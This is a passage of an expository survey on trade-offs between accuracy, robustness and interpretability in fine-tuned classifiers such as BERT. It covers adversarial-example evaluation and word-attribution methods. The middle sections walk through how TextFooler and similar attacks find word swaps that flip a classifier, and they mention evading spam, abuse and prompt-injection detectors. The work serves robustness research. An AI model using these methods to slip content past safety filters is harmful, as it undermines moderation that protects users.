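# Trade-offs between accuracy, robustness and interpretability in fine-tuned language models

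## Fine-tuned language models and the three demands made of them

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Since about 2018, the common way to make one has been to take a language model, a neural network already trained on a large general corpus (pretraining), and train it further on labelled examples of the task (fine-tuning). People who rely on these classifiers want accuracy, meaning correct answers on ordinary text; robustness, meaning answers that hold when somebody alters the text or when the text comes from an unfamiliar source; and interpretability, meaning a way to see what an answer was based on. Researchers have studied whether improving one of these has to make another worse.

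### From pretrained network to classifier

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set out the method that most later work follows. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries in BERT), and puts a special marker token in front. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, which encodes the token and its position. Twelve layers update these vectors in turn. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes, for every pair of tokens, how strongly one should influence the other, so that by the last layer each vector depends on the whole text.

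Classification needs only one of the final vectors, the one that belongs to the opening marker. Call it C. The classification head is a small matrix W with one row of weights for each label. Multiplying a row by C gives that label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(label k) = exp(W_k · C) / Σ_j exp(W_j · C)

For a two-label task on the smaller BERT, the head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, and the network beneath it has 110 million. Fine-tuning adjusts all of them, including those set in pretraining, to lower the loss, which is −log p(correct label) averaged over the labelled examples. This takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the data for most of their classification tasks, and each of their results took at most an hour on a single Google Cloud TPU.

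Pretraining sets those weights with a task that needs no labels. BERT's training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and the network has to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The network also has to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text.

Models that use context on both sides in this way are encoders. Decoders, such as the GPT models, let each token draw only on the tokens before it, which suits them to producing text one token at a time. Decoders can also classify text, and *Koa-decision* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One is to attach a light head to the last token's vector, the only vector that depends on the entire text. The other is to fine-tune the model to output a single token that stands for the label.

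### The models that recur

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained better. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT's training had stopped far too early, so they trained for longer on ten times the text and dropped the next-passage task. They also switched to a vocabulary built from bytes, which can encode any string of characters without an "unknown" token.

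ALBERT reuses one set of layer weights at every depth, which cuts the base model from 108 million parameters to 12 million. This saves memory but does not always save time, as the largest ALBERT trained about three times more slowly than the large BERT. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, also replaced BERT's next-passage task with the harder task of telling whether two consecutive passages are in the right order. DistilBERT has half of BERT's layers and is trained to reproduce BERT's output probabilities. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, report 92.82% accuracy on IMDB, a standard set of film reviews, compared with 93.46% for BERT.

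*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) changes the pretraining task. A small helper network fills the masked positions with plausible words, and the main network decides whether each token is original or replaced. The paper attributes much of the model's efficiency to learning from all the tokens rather than 15% of them. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changes the attention mechanism. It gives each token one vector for its content and another for its relative position, and computes attention from both.

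The remaining two, Pythia and Qwen2.5, are decoders. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released the *Pythia* suite in eight sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, so that researchers could study the effect of size by itself. Qwen2.5 is a general-purpose family from Alibaba. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a pretraining corpus of 18 trillion tokens, about sixty times the size of Pythia's.

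| Model | Type | Parameters | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | encoder | 110 million, 340 million | 16 GB (3.3 billion words) |
| RoBERTa | encoder | about 125 million, 360 million | over 160 GB |
| ALBERT | encoder | 12 million to 235 million | about 16 GB |
| DistilBERT | encoder | 66 million | same as BERT |
| ELECTRA | encoder | 14 million upwards | 3.3 billion tokens; 33 billion for the Large version |
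| DeBERTa | encoder | up to 1.5 billion | 78 GB for the Large version |
| Pythia | decoder | 70 million to 12 billion | about 300 billion tokens |
| Qwen2.5 | decoder | 0.5 billion to 72 billion | 18 trillion tokens |

Except for the different sizes of Pythia, almost every model in this table differs from its neighbour in more than one respect. If RoBERTa is harder to fool than BERT, the cause could be the extra text, the longer training or the vocabulary, and comparing the two published models will not separate their effects.

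### Fine-tuning beside prompting in 2026

Large commercial models can now label text without fine-tuning, but fine-tuned encoders are still used, mainly because they are cheap to run. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, list their main uses as retrieving documents for larger models, filtering those models' training text, and scoring outputs during reinforcement learning. Encoders are also used for safety screening. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) presents a compact encoder that checks text for harmful content and personal data within the time limits of a live service. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) traces renewed interest in such classifiers to ModernBERT, an updated BERT design, and cites its use in detecting prompt injection, meaning text planted to hijack a chatbot's instructions. Some of the text these detectors check comes from people trying to evade them.

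On some tasks, fine-tuned encoders are at least as accurate as prompted commercial models that cost far more to run. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four datasets, scoring them by macro F1, which is close to accuracy on balanced data like these. On news topics, the best encoder scored 94.6 and the best prompted model 91.4, but on IMDB, Claude scored 96.5 and RoBERTa 94.8. A million requests cost between 5 and 33 dollars with the encoders and between 190 and 2,700 dollars with the prompted models. Stronger commercial models have appeared since, so the accuracy figures may now overstate how well the encoders compare. The encoders also have an advantage for interpretability, because whoever runs one has its weights and full label probabilities, whereas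 a commercial interface often returns little more than the label.

Among fine-tuned models, encoders also seem competitive with decoders of the same size. *NeoMME* (2026) summarises the Ettin experiments, which compared encoders and decoders matched in shape, data and training recipe. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders did better at generation.

### One review, three properties

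A fine-tuned classifier might label the invented review "A tedious film, though the two leads are charming" as negative, which is correct, with 91% confidence. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered examples from the same source as the training data that the classifier labels correctly.

Replacing "tedious" with "wearisome" switches the classifier's output to positive, although a human reader would still call the review negative. The altered text is an adversarial example. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, automated this kind of substitution with a program called TextFooler, which fooled both BERT and older kinds of network.

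For the original review, an attribution method might give "tedious" a score of 0.6, "though" 0.1 and "charming" −0.3, where positive scores push towards the negative label. This ranking suggests that the swap worked because the classifier's answer depended mostly on one word. However, the scores come from a separate calculation that may misdescribe what the classifier did. An explanation's faithfulness is how far it reflects what the model used, and a ranking can look sensible to people without being very faithful.

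Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, offer a definition of robustness wide enough for most of the literature. If the training examples come from a distribution D, robustness is the model's performance on examples from some other distribution D′. What matters in practice is where D′ comes from. With an attacker, somebody searches the permitted alterations of each text for one that breaks the classifier, so the measure concerns the worst case:

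robust accuracy = share of examples (x, y) for which f(x′) = y for every permitted alteration x′ of x

Real attacks check only some of the possible alterations, and measures of their success differ in what they count. Testing a classifier under distribution shift involves no search for harmful alterations. The film-review classifier might be run on social media posts, another dialect or the slang of a later decade, and its score is an ordinary average over that new text. One kind of robustness does not guarantee the other. Wang and colleagues found little work on whether either carries over to the other in language, and they cite a study of image recognition in which robustness to artificial alterations brought little or no robustness to natural ones. A paper may use "robust" for only one of the two kinds. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*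 (2021) calls a classifier robust if it stays accurate on adversarial examples, a definition that does not cover accuracy under distribution shift.

The attacker's version also assumes that the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. "Wearisome" meets that condition, but "slow" might not, since many admired films are slow. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a significant portion of machine-generated alterations change the label or leave human judges divided over it. In those cases, a classifier that changes its answer may be right, but the measurement counts the change as a failure.

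In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) distinguish interpretability methods that explain a finished model from models that are explainable by construction. The word ranking is a method of the first kind. Computing it doesn't change the classifier, so it cannot lower accuracy, but the ranking may be wrong. A concept bottleneck model is explainable by construction. It might have to score the acting, plot and pacing in a review, then derive the label from those scores alone. The explanation then covers everything the last step used, but the label cannot reflect anything in the review that fits none of the concepts, so accuracy may suffer. Interpretability can therefore directly reduce accuracy in models of this kind. For word rankings, any trade-off is indirect. For example, a change to the training meant to improve robustness might make the rankings more or less faithful.

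### What a trade-off claim means

The usual way to compare candidates on several measures at once is the Pareto frontier. A candidate is off the frontier if another candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. All other candidates are on the frontier. Three of the candidates that Valdes Gonzalez ran on IMDB illustrate this.

| Candidate | Macro F1 | Median response time | Cost per million reviews |
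|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 92.7 | 235 ms | 12 dollars |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 94.8 | 622 ms | 33 dollars |
| GPT-4o, prompted without examples | 96.1 | 345 ms | 843 dollars |

If the models are compared only on F1 and response time, RoBERTa falls off the Pareto frontier because GPT-4o is both more accurate and faster. DistilBERT stays on it because it is the fastest. Both encoders ran on two ordinary processor cores, which lengthened their response times. When cost is added as a third measure, RoBERTa returns to the frontier, so all three models are on it and the choice depends on what the buyer values. Leaving out a measure can therefore make a model look like a bad choice, and a comparison that omits robustness may rule out the model that an operator under attack would want.

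A frontier is also poor evidence for a trade-off. By definition, a two-measure frontier excludes any model that another beats on both measures, so whichever models are compared, one measure must get worse along the frontier as the other improves.

Trade-off claims come in two strengths. The stronger is that a trade-off is necessary, meaning that it holds for every possible model. Suppose the permitted alterations include replacing any adjective with any other, so that "a superb film" can become "a dreadful film". Accuracy requires different labels for the two phrases, but robustness, if it means keeping the same answer under every permitted alteration, requires the same label. No classifier can meet both requirements, however large or well trained. If the permitted alterations are limited to swapping true synonyms, the conflict disappears. Theorems about accuracy and robustness are subtler,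 but they too hold only under stated assumptions about the data and the permitted alterations.

An observed trade-off holds among the models tried so far, and a better model could remove it. Park and colleagues give a recent example with a different pair of goals. Encoders pretrained with few masked tokens did better on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that are mostly classification, while heavy masking favoured BEIR, a test of document retrieval. Masking 6% of tokens gave 89.5 on GLUE and masking 50% gave 45.0 on BEIR, while a compromise of 30% scored lower on both, at 88.3 and 44.2. The pattern held at three model sizes. An extra training penalty meant to remove the trade-off raised the BEIR score somewhat but lowered the GLUE score. The group then mixed lightly and heavily masked text in each training batch, with a separate output layer for each kind, and a single encoder reached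 89.4 on GLUE and 45.1 on BEIR.

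## Measuring accuracy under attack and on unfamiliar text

Measuring clean accuracy takes a labelled test set and one run of the classifier. Accuracy under attack also depends on what the attacker may do and how long the search goes on, so two careful evaluations of the same classifier can arrive at very different figures. A typical evaluation has five steps:

1. State what the attacker may change in a text, what the attacker knows about the classifier, and how many queries the attacker may send it.
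2. Choose attack programs that fit those limits.
3. Run them on test examples that the classifier labels correctly when nobody has altered them.
4. Have people check whether the altered texts still deserve their original labels.
5. Report accuracy before and after the attack, along with the share of words changed and the number of queries.

### The attacker's limits

An attacker may misspell words, replace them, rephrase whole sentences or append irrelevant text. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each input word would change the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and read the output, which may be label probabilities or just the label (the hard-label setting). *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) ran twelve attack programs from across this range on fine-tuned classifiers,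 with at most 500 queries per text. For abuse detection, it attacked only toxic comments, because people have more reason to sneak abuse past a filter than to get harmless text blocked.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the limits on how an attacker may alter a text into four kinds. The altered text may have to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, differ from the original by only a few characters, or show no signs of tampering. Which limits apply depends on the attacker's aim. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar, whereas a spammer can use misspellings that readers still understand.

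### The parts of an attack

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) describes an attack program as having three parts. The transformation generates altered texts, for example by swapping a word for a synonym. The constraints are rules that an altered text must satisfy. The search method determines which altered texts to try, and in what order.

The search has to be selective because no program can try everything. If a text has N words and each has M possible substitutes, every word offers M + 1 choices, counting the choice to leave it alone. Multiplying these over all the words and subtracting the unaltered text gives

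number of altered texts = (M + 1)^N − 1

A 20-word review with five substitutes per word has 6^20 − 1 variants, or about 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many to test. Attack programs therefore use heuristics, which often find an adversarial example but can miss one that exists. A greedy search changes one word at a time and keeps the best change so far. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most promising. A classifier that withstands either search may still fail on variants the program never tried.

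Yoo and Qi compare their own attack, A2T, with two older ones. All three are greedy.

| Attack | How it ranks the words | Where substitutes come from | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | fall in confidence when the word is deleted | synonyms, from word vectors | same part of speech; similar sentence, by the Universal Sentence Encoder |
| BAE | fall in confidence when the word is deleted | words BERT predicts for that position | same part of speech; similar sentence, by the Universal Sentence Encoder |
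| A2T | size of the loss gradient at the word | synonyms, from word vectors | same part of speech; similar sentence, by DistilBERT |

Changing one component of an attack can affect its speed or quality. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews when it ranked words by deleting each in turn, and 8,760 seconds when it ranked them by gradient. Deletion requires a forward pass through the network for every word, while the gradient requires one forward and one backward pass for the whole text. However, only a white-box attacker can compute the gradient. Substitutes predicted by BERT fit the context but may reverse the meaning, as when "dull" replaces "charming" in "the leads are charming". Synonyms preserve the meaning better but sometimes read oddly in context.

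### TextFooler on one sentence

TextFooler is a black-box attack that uses label probabilities. In the earlier example, the classifier labels the review "A tedious film, though the two leads are charming" negative with 91% confidence. The review and all figures in this example are invented.

The program first deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier. A word's importance is the fall in confidence in the correct label:

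I(w) = p(negative | full text) − p(negative | text without w)

Without "film", confidence drops to 0.88, so "film" scores 0.03. Without "tedious", it drops to 0.31 and the label flips to positive. When a deletion flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability, here from 0.09 to 0.69, so "tedious" scores 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20. Deleting "charming" makes the classifier more confident that the review is negative, so "charming" scores below zero. TextFooler then drops function words such as "the" from the ranking and starts with "tedious".

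It then looks up the 50 nearest neighbours of "tedious" in a set of word vectors built to place synonyms close together, and keeps those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. These might include "wearisome", "laborious", "boring" and "boredom". The part-of-speech filter would remove "boredom", which is a noun. The program puts each remaining word into the review and uses a sentence encoder, a separate network that turns a sentence into a vector, to check that the new sentence is close enough to the old one. If "wearisome" and "laborious" both turn the label positive, TextFooler picks whichever leaves the sentence closer to the original, and stops. If no substitute flips the label, it keeps the one that lowers confidence most and moves to the next word in the ranking.

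The ranking accounts for much of the attack's strength. On MR, a set of single-sentence film reviews, Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The full attack took an average of 166 queries for these 20-word sentences and 1,134 for IMDB reviews, which average 215 words.

### Counting the successes

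Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and an attack then flips its answer on 611 of those 940.

attack success rate = 611 / 940 = 65%

after-attack accuracy = (940 − 611) / 1,000 = 32.9%

The 60 reviews that the classifier got wrong before the attack lower its after-attack accuracy but are left out of the success rate. After-attack accuracy equals clean accuracy times (1 − success rate). TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, so the attack's success rate was 77.3 / 90.9, or 85.0%.

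The measures can rank two classifiers differently. If a second classifier has a clean accuracy of 80% and the attack succeeds on 60% of its correct answers, its attack success rate is lower than the first classifier's, but its after-attack accuracy is slightly worse, at 32.0%. It also loses less accuracy, 48 points compared with 61. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which tests compressed language models, scores robustness by this loss, so readers also need the clean accuracy to interpret such a score.

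### When the label no longer holds

All these figures rest on the assumption that the altered text keeps its label. Morris and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative, and a human reader's judgement might well do the same.

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Jin and colleagues had people label 100 altered MR sentences and 100 altered sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The labels matched those for the originals in 92% of cases for MR and 85% for SNLI. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports a worse result for TextFooler on the task of judging whether two questions are duplicates, where people's accuracy fell to 71.5%. One cause was poor synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer"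 for "mechanical engineer".

Asthana and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 5,581 altered texts. The original label held for about 81% of the abuse texts but only 48% to 52% of the sentiment texts. One attack turned "the acting is amateurish" into "the acting is enthusiastic". These figures probably overstate how often the sentiment reversed, because they cover twelve attacks, some cruder than TextFooler, and a positive or negative text counted as changed if its median rating was neutral. However, people who write adversarial examples by hand also have difficulty preserving the sentiment. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers were asked to alter film reviews without changing the sentiment, but only 58% of the alterations that fooled the classifier preserved it.

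Loose constraints are one reason for these failures. Morris and colleagues asked judges to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that an alteration preserved the meaning. TextFooler's alterations averaged 3.28, below the 4 that stood for "agree". The group then built a stricter version with the same search method. It required a similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and it added a grammar checker. Its alterations scored about 4, but it succeeded far less often against BERT:

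| Dataset | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, strict version |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word-similarity rule accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing it raised the strict version's success rate on IMDB to 87.1%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 15.0%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the constraints. The low rates also don't show that BERT is safe, because thresholds this high rule out many legitimate synonyms, and the test didn't include paraphrases of whole sentences.

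Human checks can partly correct an attack's success rate. Suppose that annotators decide that 122 of the 611 altered reviews in the example above no longer deserve their original labels. That leaves 489 real failures, a success rate of 52% and an after-attack accuracy of 45.1%. The corrected accuracy may be too high, because the attack stopped at the first altered text that fooled the classifier. For some of those 122 reviews, a longer search might have found a text that fooled the classifier and still deserved the original label.

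### Weak attacks and unequal budgets

A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, whereas invalid examples have the opposite effect. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT to detect spam text messages and applied a fixed series of edits, such as writing a zero for an "o" and adding a polite closing phrase. None of the spam messages they display got past the classifier. But they did not adapt the edits to the classifier's responses, and they state that this was not an automated attack. In a companion experiment on images of handwritten digits, a longer search made the attack much more effective. With the same limit on changes to the pixels, accuracy was 60.20% under a one-step attack and 32.47% under a 20-step attack.

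In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found a larger effect in text. They attacked retrievers, which are models that rank passages by relevance to a query. The attack edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first. One retriever had been trained on texts with scrambled characters and words, and the attack used the same kinds of edit.

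| Search budget | Success rate, ordinary retriever | Success rate, trained retriever |
|---|---|---|
| 128 steps, 64 candidates per step | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 512 steps, 256 candidates per step | 99.66% | 78.01% |

Most attacks on the trained retriever succeed when the attacker has sixteen times as many candidates, although the training seems to have nearly solved the problem under the smaller budget. Even under the larger budget, the training slowed the attacker down, raising the average number of steps per attack from 63 to 263, counting failures as 512. The number of steps is a useful extra measure when nearly every attack succeeds.

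Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than other researchers had for GeneticAttack, an earlier program that uses a genetic algorithm, but TextFooler's apparent advantage came from looser constraints. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on MR under the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with TextFooler's constraints and by 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones. However, it also used far more queries. Under TextFooler's constraints, it used about 3,226 per text, compared with 77 for TextFooler's greedy search, so a cap of a few hundred queries could reverse the order.

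Query caps affect long texts most. In the *TCAB* experiments, which stopped at 500 queries, TextFooler succeeded on 94% of the short film-review sentences in the SST-2 dataset but only 51% of IMDB reviews. Jin and colleagues needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review, so the cap probably explains part of the difference.

### How AdvGLUE filtered its examples

One way to compare models fairly is to generate altered texts once, check them, and test every model on the same set. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE* for five GLUE tasks, using 14 attack methods to produce AdvGLUE, a benchmark with 4,978 test examples.

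The automatic attacks ran against three stand-in models: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas. A program then kept only the examples that fooled all three and, for word-level attacks, changed no more than 15% of the words. For attacks that restructure sentences, it kept the texts most similar to their originals. Five annotators labelled each remaining example, which stayed in the set if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

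The table shows the results of applying these filters to the output of the five word-level attacks, as percentages of all the examples that fooled their first target. SST-2 is the sentiment task. In MNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another; in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question; and in QQP, whether two questions are duplicates.

| Task | Did not fool the other models | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose another label | Kept |
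|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Wang and colleagues say that around 90% of the generated examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators, but their own breakdown does not support this. Although the filters rejected about 90% or more, most of the rejected examples never reached an annotator, and failing to fool a second model does not show whether a text has kept its meaning. Annotators saw 15% to 23% of the examples and rejected 53% to 71% of those. That is still a high failure rate, but it may not hold for the unfiltered output, because an alteration that fools three models at once may be more likely than most to have changed the label.

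About a third of the final test set did not go through these filters. This third consists of texts with harmless distractions added, such as a random web address, and examples that people wrote or built from templates.

A fixed set of adversarial examples such as AdvGLUE is easy to reuse, and its labels are fairly reliable. But it measures resistance to examples that worked against older models, because nobody searches for the weaknesses of the model being tested. Attacking a new model directly could well lower its accuracy further.

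### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations often use a large language model to check the altered texts. *LBA* (2026) presents a hard-label attack for small query budgets and uses GPT-4o to judge the results. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original MR sentences correctly. Across the five attacks the paper compares, the altered sentences scored between 60.6% and 66.2% on its measure of preserved meaning and between 28% and 38% on its measure of fluency. Doubtful labels are evidently still common. GPT-4o can also be wrong, since an alteration that fools BERT may fool it too.

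*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written text, scores 2,000 pairs of original and altered texts with an automatic similarity measure and GPT-4o ratings. Three people also reviewed 300 of the pairs. At least 92% were fluent and still on topic. The study counts an attack as successful if it fools any one of several detectors, which gives a higher success rate than testing against a single detector would. It also repeats the test after standardising unusual characters and stripping invisible ones, which some attacks depend on and a defender can remove with almost no effort.

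A generative model's answers may vary from run to run, so an answer that changes after an edit might have changed anyway. *JevAdvBench* (2026) therefore compares the effect of an attack with a noise floor, the variation expected without an attack. It also tests whether a rule for withholding low-confidence answers still works under attack. Some models refuse to answer certain texts. *PivotAttack* (2026) excludes those texts, so its success rates for these models cover only the texts they answered.

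*PivotAttack* also shows why the share of words changed should be reported with the success rate. In one of its comparisons on Yelp, the new attack had a higher success rate than an older one (12.9% versus 11.1%) and changed fewer words, which is a clear improvement. On MR, its success rate was also higher (51.5% versus 48.8%), but it changed 6.0% of the words while the older attack changed 5.1%, so part of its lead may come from heavier editing.

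### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

Testing under distribution shift requires a second labelled test set from a different source. If a film-review classifier scores 94% on held-out reviews and 86% on social media posts about films, the gap is 8 percentage points. This gap is hard to interpret because the posts might be harder to classify even for a classifier trained on posts.

Comparing models by their accuracy gaps can also mislead. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of two models, one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on unfamiliar data and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the unfamiliar data despite its larger gap. To separate robustness from general accuracy, the paper proposes effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data minus the accuracy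 expected from its score on familiar data.

The expectation comes from other models. As *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) explains, one plots a pool of ordinary models by their accuracy on the two sets and fits a straight line. The axes use the logit scale, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If β(x) is the expected accuracy on unfamiliar data for a model that scores x on familiar data, then

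logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

effective robustness = accuracy on unfamiliar data − β(accuracy on familiar data)

where w and b are the slope and intercept of the line. Suppose that for ordinary models the odds of a correct answer halve on the new data, so that w = 1 and b = −ln 2. A model with 80% on familiar data has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 66.7%. The first model's 75% is therefore 8.3 points above expectation. For the second model, odds of 9 to 1 become 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%, and its 76% is 5.8 points below.

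High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful. On a balanced two-label task, a coin flip scores 50% on both the familiar and unfamiliar test sets. The line in this example predicts 33.3% on the unfamiliar set for a model that scores 50% on the familiar one, so the coin flip has an effective robustness of 16.7 points. The 2020 paper therefore adds relative robustness, the change that an intervention makes to accuracy on the unfamiliar data, and recommends an intervention only if it improves both effective and relative robustness.

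The line also depends on which models are used to fit it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines for image models trained on two different datasets. Language models have the same problem, because text unlike BERT's pretraining data may resemble some of RoBERTa's much larger pretraining corpus.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) documents some natural shifts for which accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data do not follow a linear trend, and points out that adversarial attacks on images do not produce one either. Models with ordinary training have almost no robustness to those attacks, however accurate they are, while several special training methods provide substantial robustness.

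## Measuring whether explanations can be trusted

A test set gives the correct label for each text but not the correct explanation, because nobody knows in advance which words a network with 110 million weights will rely on. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by deleting the words an explanation ranks highest, retraining the classifier from a different starting point, or building models whose decision rule they already know. They have run many of these tests on LIME and integrated gradients, two methods of scoring words.

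### How LIME scores words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works on any classifier because it needs only the output probabilities. It explains one prediction at a time:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the label in question.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, π = exp(−D² / σ²), where σ sets how fast the weight falls.
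4. Choose a small number of words and fit a linear model g that predicts the recorded probabilities from which of those words are present. The fit minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies z, where f is the classifier.
5. Report each word's coefficient in g as its score.

TextFooler ranks words by deleting them one at a time. LIME also tries copies of the text with several words removed, which helps when words provide the same evidence. In "a tedious, dull film", deleting either adjective might barely change the model's output because the other remains, but deleting both would show that the pair matters.

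Explanations can expose a flaw that clean accuracy does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to an older type of classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied partly on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Posts from another source would probably lack this cue, so the classifier would do worse on them.

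LIME explains a prediction by randomly deleting words from the input and fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs. A linear model cannot represent how "not" reverses "good", so LIME may fit poorly where the classifier's output depends on combinations of words. Because the deletions are random, a second run may also give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's fitting process itself adds uncertainty.

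### How integrated gradients scores words

Someone who has the classifier's weights can use gradients instead. The simplest method scores each word by the gradient at the original text, but this fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though it is responsible for the whole rise.

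Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that carries no information. For text, they recommend setting all the word vectors to zero. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x and accumulates the gradients along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

F is the classifier's output, x_i is one number in the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero for the second half, so the integral is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise in the output. In practice, a program replaces the integral with the average gradient at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points along the path. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its vector.

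The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If the output is 0.91 for a review and 0.50 for the baseline, the word scores sum to 0.41. But there is more than one reasonable way to divide that total. Suppose F returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the real inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because only that input limits the output. The Shapley method, which averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added, gives half the credit to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. SHAP, another widely used tool, estimates Shapley scores.

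### Faithful, plausible and stable explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. An explanation that ranks "tedious" as the most important word in the review "A tedious film, though the two leads are charming" is plausible. But if the classifier relied on "though", perhaps because most training reviews with that word were negative, the explanation is unfaithful and would mislead someone debugging the classifier. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

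An explanation method is stable if its word scores stay similar when the text changes slightly, for example when "film" becomes "movie". Stability does not guarantee faithfulness. A method that always gave the first word the top score would be stable, but its scores would not reflect how the classifier used the text. A faithful explanation may also have to change after a small edit if the edit makes the classifier rely on different words.

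### Testing explanations by deleting words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. Agreement with these markings is a measure of plausibility. For faithfulness, the benchmark uses two deletion tests, where m is the model's confidence in the label it chose for the full text:

comprehensiveness = m(full text) − m(text without the top-ranked words)

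sufficiency = m(full text) − m(top-ranked words alone)

A good explanation identifies the words the model relied on. Removing those words makes the model much less confident (high comprehensiveness), while keeping only those words leaves its confidence near the original level (low sufficiency).

Both results depend on how many words count as top-ranked. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, averages over several cut-offs. For a single text, the version that Yoo and Qi use is

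AOPC = [1 / (K + 1)] × Σ_{k=1}^{K} [m(full text) − m(text without the top k words)]

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a review is negative, and an attribution method has ranked its words.

| Words removed | Confidence | Fall from 0.95 |
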